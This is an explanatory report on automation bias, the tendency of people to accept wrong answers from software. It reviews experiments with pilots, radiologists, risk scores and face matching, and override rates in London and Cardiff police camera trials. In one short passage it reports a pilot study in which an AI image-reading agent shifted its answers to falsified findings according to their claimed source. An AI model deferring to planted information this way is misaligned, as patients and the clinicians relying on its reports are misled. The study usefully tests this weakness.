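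## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's wrong answer by planting errors in its output and counting the people who accept them. This rate can't be determined from court files. Psychologists ran some of the best-known early experiments in flight simulators, because automation was taking over much of a pilot's work. Other researchers have since tested doctors, military cadets and people predicting whether defendants would be rearrested.

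### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's wrong prompt, either because they did not check it or because they trusted it over other evidence. For example, a store employee might throw out an innocent shopper after a false alert. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, an employee might stop watching the aisles because the cameras flag known thieves, and so miss a thief who isn't on the list.

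Human reviewers mainly guard against commission errors, but they can make omission errors too. Robert Williams's current license photo was missing from Michigan's candidate lists. Nothing on the lists indicated this, and there is no sign that anybody noticed.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, usually because other tasks need attention. The two overlap, because someone who isn't watching will also miss what the machine fails to report. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes, can occur without a machine. Automation bias and confirmation bias can affect the same case. A detective who treats a face match as an identification may be showing automation bias. If he then nudges an unsure witness toward the suspect, as an officer did in Christopher Gatlin's case, confirmation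 bias is the likelier explanation, because by then he is acting on his own belief.

### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

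Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at the instruments.

| | With the aid | Without it |
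|---|---|---|
| Share missed of the six events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Share followed of the six wrong directions | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong directions, and only one student followed none. On average, these students believed the aid's directions were right 82 percent of the time, though they were actually right 94 percent of the time. People can evidently follow a machine's wrong answer even when they know it makes mistakes, so warning them about those mistakes may not help much.

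The aid still reduced the students' total errors, because it was usually right. That may justify using it in a cockpit, but when software is used to make decisions about people, some of its errors will harm someone whom an unaided human would have treated correctly.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students to verify every direction, and displaying the word "verify" on the screen made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.8 for those given the normal training, but both groups missed about the same number of unannounced events.

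The result for pairs raises doubts about relying on a second person to catch errors, as the Detroit police and, by its own account, Uber did. But the experiment was not an ideal test of this practice, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

### Why it happens

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. People with several things to do pay less attention to a task that a machine also covers, and may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

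Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's follow-up supports a slightly milder conclusion, since training reduced commission errors by about a third, although trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions.

People may rely too much on a machine when tasks are complex or time is short, according to earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI, or when a correction took extra work. A benefits office creates the same problem if an official can accept a recommendation with one click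 but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

Checking can also seem pointless when a machine is nearly always right. In 2026, officers confirmed only about one in 170 alerts from London's live cameras as false. An officer who believed every alert would almost always have been right, and could easily have handled 100 without meeting a false one. In a review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

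Better software can make reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 100 decisions and its reviewer catches half of them, so five get through. An upgrade cuts the errors to one in 100, but the reviewer becomes less alert and catches only one error in five. An average of 0.8 errors per 100 decisions then get through. Far fewer people receive a wrong decision, but the reviewer is less likely to notice when someone does.

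This explanation fits live alerts better than Michigan's candidate lists, where nearly every face was wrong.

Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Imagine a loan officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 10 percent. The software gives 40 percent. The officer thinks this is too high because the applicant has a steady job, and settles on 30. Although the officer disagreed with the software, its score still moved the estimate two-thirds of the way from 10 to 40. An organization would be wrong to count this as independent judgment just because the officer changed the figure.

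People may also follow a computer to minimize their own responsibility, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes. An officer who ignores an alert will have to explain why if the wanted man commits another crime, while an officer who acts on a false alert can blame the software. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl which suggests that people find it easier to shift the blame for a bad outcome when they have delegated the task to a machine rather than a person.

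In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong directions, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. According to *Computer Says No*, people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. But officials who fear blame for overruling the machine may already know that its output is doubtful, in which case a course on automation bias would not change their behavior.

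### Risk scores and stereotypes

The students in the simulator could check the aid against a gauge, but officials who make decisions about people often have to rely on a prediction that nobody can check at the time. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people in the United States to predict whether defendants would commit a crime or miss a court date if a judge released them before trial. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some participants also saw a risk score from software that Green and Chen had built to resemble the tools used in American courts.

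Participants who did not see the score wrongly rated 17.7 percent of the defendants who stayed out of trouble as high risk, compared with 14.8 percent for participants who saw it and 10.1 percent for the software alone. People therefore did better with the software than without it, but worse than if they had copied its answers. Only about 24 percent of those who saw the score outperformed it. More confident participants tended to do worse, and people's opinions of the software's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been in their 25 cases.

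Green and Chen also calculated how strongly the score influenced people:

influence = (prediction with score − prediction without score) ÷ (score − prediction without score)

A risk score has an influence of 0 if people ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. If people put a defendant's risk at 40 percent unaided and at 52 percent after seeing a score of 60, they have moved 12 of the 20 points toward the score, so its influence is 0.6. Scores higher than people's unaided predictions had an average influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Lower scores had an influence of about 0.6 for both groups.

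Participants also went above the score in 30 percent of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22 percent for white defendants. This seems to be partly because they counted some facts twice. For example, they raised their predictions for defendants with more prior arrests, which the software had already taken into account. A human with the final say can therefore add bias, even when they are there to remove it.

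The participants were not judges, and they could not speak to the defendants. Apart from race and gender, they had no facts that the software lacked. The experiment is good evidence that people add little by weighing the same data again. It is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who hears the affected person's side, as a right to contest is supposed to ensure.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested several ways of presenting the scores, this time for loans as well as pretrial release. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate, but people did not adjust their reliance on the software to match its performance in any of them.

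Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, examined whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser. In their first experiment in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. The participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

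Their second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Human review is therefore least effective for people who face such stereotypes when the software's mistake matches what the official already expects.

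Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert to the danger. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Officials may also be more careful when answering a survey than on a busy day at work.

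These studies found no automation bias, but they compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert, and people could have deferred too much to both. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which this happened. Humans had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. It hardly matters to a patient or a benefits claimant whether the person in charge deferred to software or to a colleague.

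### Professionals in their own field

Students and online volunteers may defer because they don't know the subject, so experiments with professionals are more informative. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the European Data Protection Supervisor uses as an example, tested 27 radiologists. They rated mammograms with suggestions labeled as an AI system's, and 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

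Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare results after correct suggestions with results after wrong ones, not with results after no suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping.

*Source-Dependent Deference* tested an AI agent that reads medical images. After the agent had produced its own answer, the researchers gave it false findings, and how likely it was to change its answer depended on the source they attributed the findings to. This was only a pilot study, but it is a reason to doubt that a company could solve the problem by having a second AI system review the first one's decisions.

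*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% mark to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make these new mistakes more frequent, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

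The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7 percent of its wrong answers. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protected them from bad advice but risked making them ignore good advice.

### People who reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, even when the machine is known to be more reliable. Green and Chen cite research in which people forgave a human's errors more readily than an algorithm's. An official who sees software make one obvious mistake may then ignore its advice in the many cases where it is right.

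Kahn and colleagues measured algorithm aversion and automation bias in the same task. In 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken an earlier survey in 2022. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

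The public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of the trials analyzed, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that it had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

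Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds, they were right 77 percent of the time, while the public was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If skill explains the difference, teaching reviewers their own job may protect them more than teaching them about AI.

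A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) analyzes the earlier survey, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the most experienced had better-calibrated trust. A short introductory course could therefore lead a skeptical official to rely on AI too much.

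### How much it depends on the task

Automation bias was strong in the flight simulator, where the students were busy and the aid gave its advice first, and among the radiologists, whose images were already marked with a suggestion. It was weaker among the pathology experts and the cadets, who had committed to an answer before they saw any advice. These comparisons are rough, because the tasks differed in many other ways. But the order may matter, because a person who has already formed a view can notice when the machine's answer is different.

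Having other evidence to check the output against also matters, although the simulator shows that people do not always use it. An officer comparing two faces has no gauge to consult that is always right. When nobody can verify the output, people may have little choice but to trust it or reject it on instinct.

Rejecting more outputs does not make someone a better reviewer. Suppose four reviewers each receive 1,000 fraud alerts, of which 10 are wrong.

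| Reviewer | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 100% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 2 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 20% |
| Investigates each alert | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 5.8% |

The reviewer who decides at random overrules the software more than three times as often as the one who investigates, but catches a quarter as many of its errors. The important measure is how much more often a reviewer rejects wrong alerts than correct ones, and that difference is zero for anyone who treats all alerts alike.

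A reviewer who rejected everything would protect all 10 innocent people, but no organization could keep using the software that way, and the organization would probably replace the reviewer. Distrusting every answer also harms people when the software's answer is in their favor. A judge who ignores all risk scores may jail a defendant whom the software correctly rated as low risk.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

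## How well do people check a face that software has picked?

An officer who checks a face match is usually comparing two pictures of a stranger, which is harder than it seems. Most of us recognize friends and relatives at a glance, even in bad photos, because we have seen them from many angles and in all kinds of light. We know a stranger's face only from the pictures in front of us.

People get about 10 to 20 percent of face comparisons wrong with good photographs, and often more than 30 percent when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). Years of experience don't necessarily help. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with the photos on ID cards.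 The officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else, and on a standard test they did no better than the general public.

Individual officers scored from 57 to 95 percent. An officer at the bottom of that range does little better than guessing and may not know it, because people have only moderate insight into their own ability. An employer who wants good reviewers therefore has to test them.

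### Choosing from a candidate list

Those officers compared one face with one photo, but someone reviewing a face search has to compare a face with a list of candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with Australian passport photos and software from Cognitec, which also supplies the UK's police database. Each screen showed an applicant and the eight most similar faces the software had found among more than a million passport photos. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that none of the faces matched.

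| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who answered "not there" every time, without looking, would have scored 50 percent, catching no fraudsters but accusing no innocent applicants. Carragher and Hancock report that in an earlier experiment, 36 students with no time limit rejected only 45 percent of the lists that did not contain the applicant and picked a stranger from the other 55 percent.

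The passport officers normally checked about 60 candidate lists a day, but those with more years of service were no more accurate. The specialists did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed the right face as often as everyone else. This caution is useful when a wrong pick can lead to an arrest. But White and colleagues tested only seven specialists and could not tell whether their advantage came from training, talent or regular feedback from co-workers.

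The test was easier than police work in that passport photos are much better than most security footage, but harder in that many of the photos were taken years apart. Half of the lists contained the right person, whereas by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. White and colleagues expect people to miss more matches when matches are that rare.

Candidate lists are difficult mainly because the software has already picked out the lookalikes, which also made the police line-ups misleading. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like you to fool a careful reviewer. A reviewer comparing you with random strangers would almost never see one. But a database of a million people contains about ten, and good software will put them at the top of the list. A larger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes.

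The evidence fits this explanation. In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people made mistakes 30 percent of the time when looking for a face among ten that researchers had chosen by hand from a much smaller collection. Aging explains some of the difference from White and colleagues' results, because Bruce's pictures were taken minutes apart. But aging only made it harder to find the right person, so it cannot explain why people picked so many strangers when the applicant was not on the list.

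White and colleagues also found that people did slightly better with applicants who were not white (52 percent correct, compared with 48 percent for white applicants). People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants.

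Carragher and Hancock describe a study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list of candidates grew. The analyst in the Williams case had two lists of 243 candidates.

### Seeing the verdict first

Sometimes the software also indicates whether two pictures show the same person. An alert on a store employee's phone, for example, implies that they do. Several experiments have tested how such a result affects the person who checks it.

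*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modeled on airport passport gates, where a human supervises the software. In each experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person twice. A label on each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 percent of the labels were right, 20 percent wrong and 20 percent unresolved. The students knew that some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs they judged correctly.

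| | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore the labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Told to ignore the labels: two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Told to check the labels: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Told to check the labels: two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The last row matters most to someone whom software has wrongly matched. When a pair showed two different people, a correct "different" label hardly improved the students' accuracy compared with no label, but a false "same" label lowered it by about 21 points.

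In the third experiment, every label was correct for the first two-thirds of the task, and at the start the students learned after each answer whether they were right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right. This suggests that people check less well after they have come to trust a system. But each student saw only one pair of different people wrongly labelled "same" in that experiment, and three in each of the others, so the exact figures are uncertain.

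Fysh and Bindemann's results could mean that the labels distracted people from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with 376 volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who got pairs of celebrities wrong. The others judged 12 difficult pairs on paper. One group saw no labels, another saw labels said to come from a computer, and a third saw labels said to come from a human. Howard and colleagues then separated two things that a simple accuracy score mixes together:

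sensitivity = z(true "same" answers) − z(false "same" answers)

criterion = −½ × [z(true "same" answers) + z(false "same" answers)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well people can tell whether two faces belong to the same person. The criterion measures how much resemblance they require before they answer "same".

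| Label | True "same" answers | False "same" answers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity are small enough to be due to chance, but the criterion clearly differed between the two labels. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to say "same" after reading that someone or something else had said so. A reviewer can therefore study both pictures carefully and still be swayed, and an employer would not notice this by measuring how long the review took.

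Labels from a human and from a computer had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. The shift was smaller than in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, possibly because half of the labels here were wrong, making them less persuasive.

Software seems to influence people more when faces are hard to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the software's verdict moved people's judgments more when the people pictured wore masks. The search that led to Christopher Gatlin's arrest used a picture of a masked man.

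### People who overrule a good system

The verdicts in these experiments were wrong far more often than those of modern software. Carragher and Hancock tested a much more accurate system. In their first experiment, 99 people judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84. For the second set, 53 of them also saw the system's verdicts, which were right 97.6 percent of the time, and the researchers told them this accuracy rate.

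Accuracy rose from 75 to 83 percent among people who saw the software's verdicts and stayed at 75 percent in the group without help. Copying every verdict would have given them a score of 97.6 percent, so people who saw the verdicts must have overruled a correct one in at least 14 of every 100 pairs. They did not make up for this by catching the software's mistakes. When it wrongly judged two different people to be the same person, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than for the same pairs without help, although that figure comes from only two pairs.

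In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the software fail only on pairs of faces that people normally find easy, judging them with over 89 percent accuracy when unaided. Participants still often accepted its errors. Apparently, people can accept wrong verdicts that they would have avoided on their own, even while rejecting many correct ones in the same session.

People might do better if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the software's. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They answered, then saw a verdict from software that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could change their answer without seeing the faces again. Average accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent. The verdict led people to correct a wrong answer 1,513 times and to abandon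 a right one 138 times.

That is a good trade overall, but only because the software was accurate. When the software got a pair wrong, people gave up a right answer in 18 percent of cases. They did so a third of the time when their first answer had been a guess, but only 7 percent of the time when they had felt sure. People with less time to look changed their answers more often. Hua and colleagues did not find that people with less time accepted more of the software's errors, but the test included only two errors at each speed, too few to rule this out.

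### Scores, criminal records and police staff

Search systems often show a similarity score beside each candidate, and some also show personal details. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to act as facial examiners. The participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and could choose one or none.

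In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were about equally likely to choose any of the three. In the other task, each candidate had a randomly assigned biographical note. The man with a record of similar crimes received 51 percent of the wrong identifications. A man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery still received 26 percent.

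Overall, 74 percent of participants chose an innocent man in the first task and 57 percent did in the second. These shares may differ in real searches. Most participants failed a test of whether they had read the information, which could explain why so many overlooked the alibi. The candidates also didn't look very similar to the robber, so a real search could produce more convincing wrong faces.

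Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the search system that Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates, and tried it on 180 untrained people. Here too, showing similarity percentages made no significant difference to accuracy. The layout mattered more. When the right person was missing, participants wrongly chose somebody from 28 percent of the lists if they saw a grid of faces, and from about 40 percent if they saw the faces one at a time or in a column of four.

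Professionals may react differently to a ranking. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match. The experiment used fingerprints rather than faces, but it is a reason not to assume that experts ignore which candidate the software ranks first.

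Some police forces use super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* confirmed that such officers were unusually good at difficult comparisons, including candidate lists. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 police and civilian super-recognizers with forensic examiners and neural networks on a very hard professional test. All three were similarly accurate, but the super-recognizers decided quickly, felt very confident and leaned toward answering "same person", while the examiners worked slowly and favored neither answer. A force that chooses reviewers only for accuracy could therefore end up with people too ready to confirm a match.

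Many of the people who run face recognition searches have not completed formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents using face recognition had done so. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### When two judgments beat one

Some of the best evidence for combining people and software comes from a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues. They collected judgments from a facial examiner and an algorithm separately and then merged them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that one examiner combined with the algorithm reached perfect accuracy on the test, which neither had achieved alone.

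This method, called fusion, takes a weighted average of the two judgments. If the examiner thinks the faces are probably different and the software gives a very high similarity score, the average comes out as "same". A confident examiner can also outweigh a borderline score.

Fusion works because the two judgments are independent. Suppose the software is wrong on 5 pairs in 100, the examiner is wrong on 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong on the same pair only once in 200 pairs. They will disagree on 14 pairs in 100, and each disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. If the examiner instead sees the software's verdict first and accepts half of its mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5 pairs in 100, five times as often, with no disagreement to reveal the error.

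The examiner's skill probably contributed to the result too, since most of the less successful experiments used students or online volunteers. No real pair of judges is completely independent, and some faces are hard for both people and software. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people working alone got about 11 percent of pairs wrong when the software had been right, but 26 percent when it had been wrong.

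The same experiment tested whether people do better if they decide first and see the software's verdict only when it contradicts them. The 86 participants were 93.2 percent accurate in the end, slightly above the software's 92.5 percent but not significantly better than when they saw the verdict from the start. On the pairs that the software got wrong, they did worse than when they saw its verdict from the start. In a quarter of those cases they had made the same mistake as the software, so they did not see its verdict, and in some of the others they changed a right answer to the software's wrong one.

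Making a first judgment alone therefore differs slightly from fusion, which keeps the examiner's judgment in the final result with a weight set in advance. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, participants could discard their first judgment.

Algorithms have improved much since 2018, so people have less to add. The neural network behind Carragher and Hancock's simulated system got all 168 of their pairs right, so they had to insert errors deliberately, as did Hua and colleagues. Suppose software makes one mistake in 1,000 comparisons and a reviewer, working alone, makes 100. If the reviewer's answer is always final, the reviewer will correct at most one error and introduce about 100. A sensible weighted average of the two answers would give the reviewer almost no influence.

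This applies to good photographs. Even the best systems struggle with poor or badly lit images, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, and those are common in criminal cases. People struggle with them too, and White and colleagues note that trained examiners' advantage is clearest when the pictures are good. Skilled examiners may therefore add the least with poor images, which are the ones police most need help with.

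### What a reviewer adds to a search

Even with a better algorithm, somebody still has to reject the innocent people whom a search returns. In the earlier example of 10 million faces, we expected 10 wrong matches and 0.45 true ones, so about 4 percent were right. Suppose a reviewer now accepts 90 percent of the true matches and 10 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 0.405 true matches and one wrong one:

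0.405 ÷ (0.405 + 1) = 29 percent

The reviewer's check makes an accepted match about seven times as likely to be right, but most accepted matches are still wrong. If seeing the software's verdict leads the reviewer to accept 50 percent of wrong matches, five innocent people are accepted as matches, and the chance that an accepted match is right falls to about 7 percent. The table adds the rates that the experiments measured.

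| Reviewer | True matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Chance that an accepted match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Example: judges independently | 90% | 10% | 29% |
| Example: swayed by the verdict | 90% | 50% | 7% |
| Howard and colleagues: no label | 70% | 19% | 14% |
| Howard and colleagues: told "same" | 72% | 25% | 11% |
| Fysh and Bindemann: unresolved label | 74% | 31% | 10% |
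| Fysh and Bindemann: told "same" | 85% | 52% | 7% |

The experimental rows come from untrained people judging one pair of faces at a time, so they are only a rough guide to what a police analyst would do. They suggest that a verdict can do real harm, though less than in the example, partly because these reviewers already accepted many wrong faces without one.

The example's 10 percent is not especially pessimistic for an independent reviewer. When students in a study by White and colleagues looked at eight wrong faces, they picked one of them 55 percent of the time, which works out to about 7 percent per face.

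For nine out of ten accepted matches to be right, the reviewer would have to accept fewer than one in every 200 wrong faces while accepting 90 percent of the true ones. None of the groups in these experiments came close. An ordinary inquiry could achieve almost the same result. If the independent reviewer passed the accepted names to a detective who could rule out 19 of every 20 innocent people by checking where they had been, and who never ruled out the burglar, about 89 percent of the remaining matches would be right.

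## How often do officials overrule the systems they use?

Unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment, an organization usually doesn't know which of its software's answers are wrong. But it can easily count its override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the software's output. In the real systems described below, that rate ranged from about 1 percent to 97 percent.

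### London's first trials

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe the last six tests, which they watched from the control room and the street. The software sent an alert when a passer-by's similarity to someone on the watchlist reached 0.55. Officers in a van then compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, colleagues on the street stopped the person and checked their identity.

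| What happened to the alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts included in the analysis | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts (38 percent), but almost two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong ones, so the override rate does not show that they checked carefully. Nobody established who the 16 rejected people were. Even if officers were right about all of them, and the four people lost in the crowd really were on the watchlist, officers accepted 14 of 30 wrong alerts (47 percent). This is close to the rate in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, where students accepted 52 percent of the false "same" labels.

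Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. They first rejected one about midway through the third test, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. They rejected alerts more often after that. Fussey and Murray observed that officers grew more confident in their own judgment, although the watchlists and locations were also changing. Briefings may have encouraged the early trust. Officers were told at briefings never to rely on an alert alone, but at one briefing an officer also called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded".

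Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether to accept a match. Each time, an officer on the street tried to stop the person, even when those in the van later rejected the match. During the last test, the officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed among themselves.

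For the two tests in Romford, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received the alerts directly. The force intended this as a second check, but street officers never rejected a match that the team in the van had accepted, and they frequently stopped people whose matches the team had rejected or was still discussing. On at least five occasions in the last test, street officers made the decision to stop someone. Two of those matches were right and three were wrong. One of the people wrongly matched was a 14-year-old schoolboy, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street. The team in the van later judged that match not credible.

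Officers also had little time to assess an alert. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a person would walk past the officers within seconds of an alert. In Soho, the radio failed and an officer jumped out of the van to chase a person the system had matched. When officers compared the pictures later, they noticed the eyes were a different color.

Forty-two alerts are too few for precise rates, and a far smaller share of the alerts from London's cameras is false today.

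### The same job in Cardiff

South Wales Police tested similar cameras in 2017 and 2018. Around the Champions League final in Cardiff, the software produced 2,632 alerts and officers judged 78 credible, an override rate of 97 percent. At the force's other events over the following months, officers rejected 70 percent of 268 alerts, though they accepted all six at a Liam Gallagher concert.

The 97 percent figure for Cardiff mostly reflects how bad the alerts were. Many of the watchlist photos for the final were poor, and the software matched them to the wrong people. It's unlikely that the officers there were that much more careful than those in London. The force later raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59, which removes the weakest matches before an officer sees them. This can lower the override rate even if officers check matches the same way as before.

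Officers also differed in how much they trusted the alerts. One operator, whose van kept producing false alerts, came to distrust them on a day when colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. Trainers told operators to ignore the similarity scores and look at the faces, but operators often read high scores aloud. In several London cases, a high score swayed officers toward making a stop.

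Boredom may also affect whether officers overrule an alert. One of the Stratford tests produced a single alert in ten hours, which officers accepted even though it was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether people are more inclined to accept an alert after a long quiet period.

### Polish job centers

In 2014 Poland's government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how, in almost 350 towns and cities, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer and the software calculated a profile from 24 pieces of data, such as age, disability and time out of work. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were placed in a group excluded from most programs for getting people back to work, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

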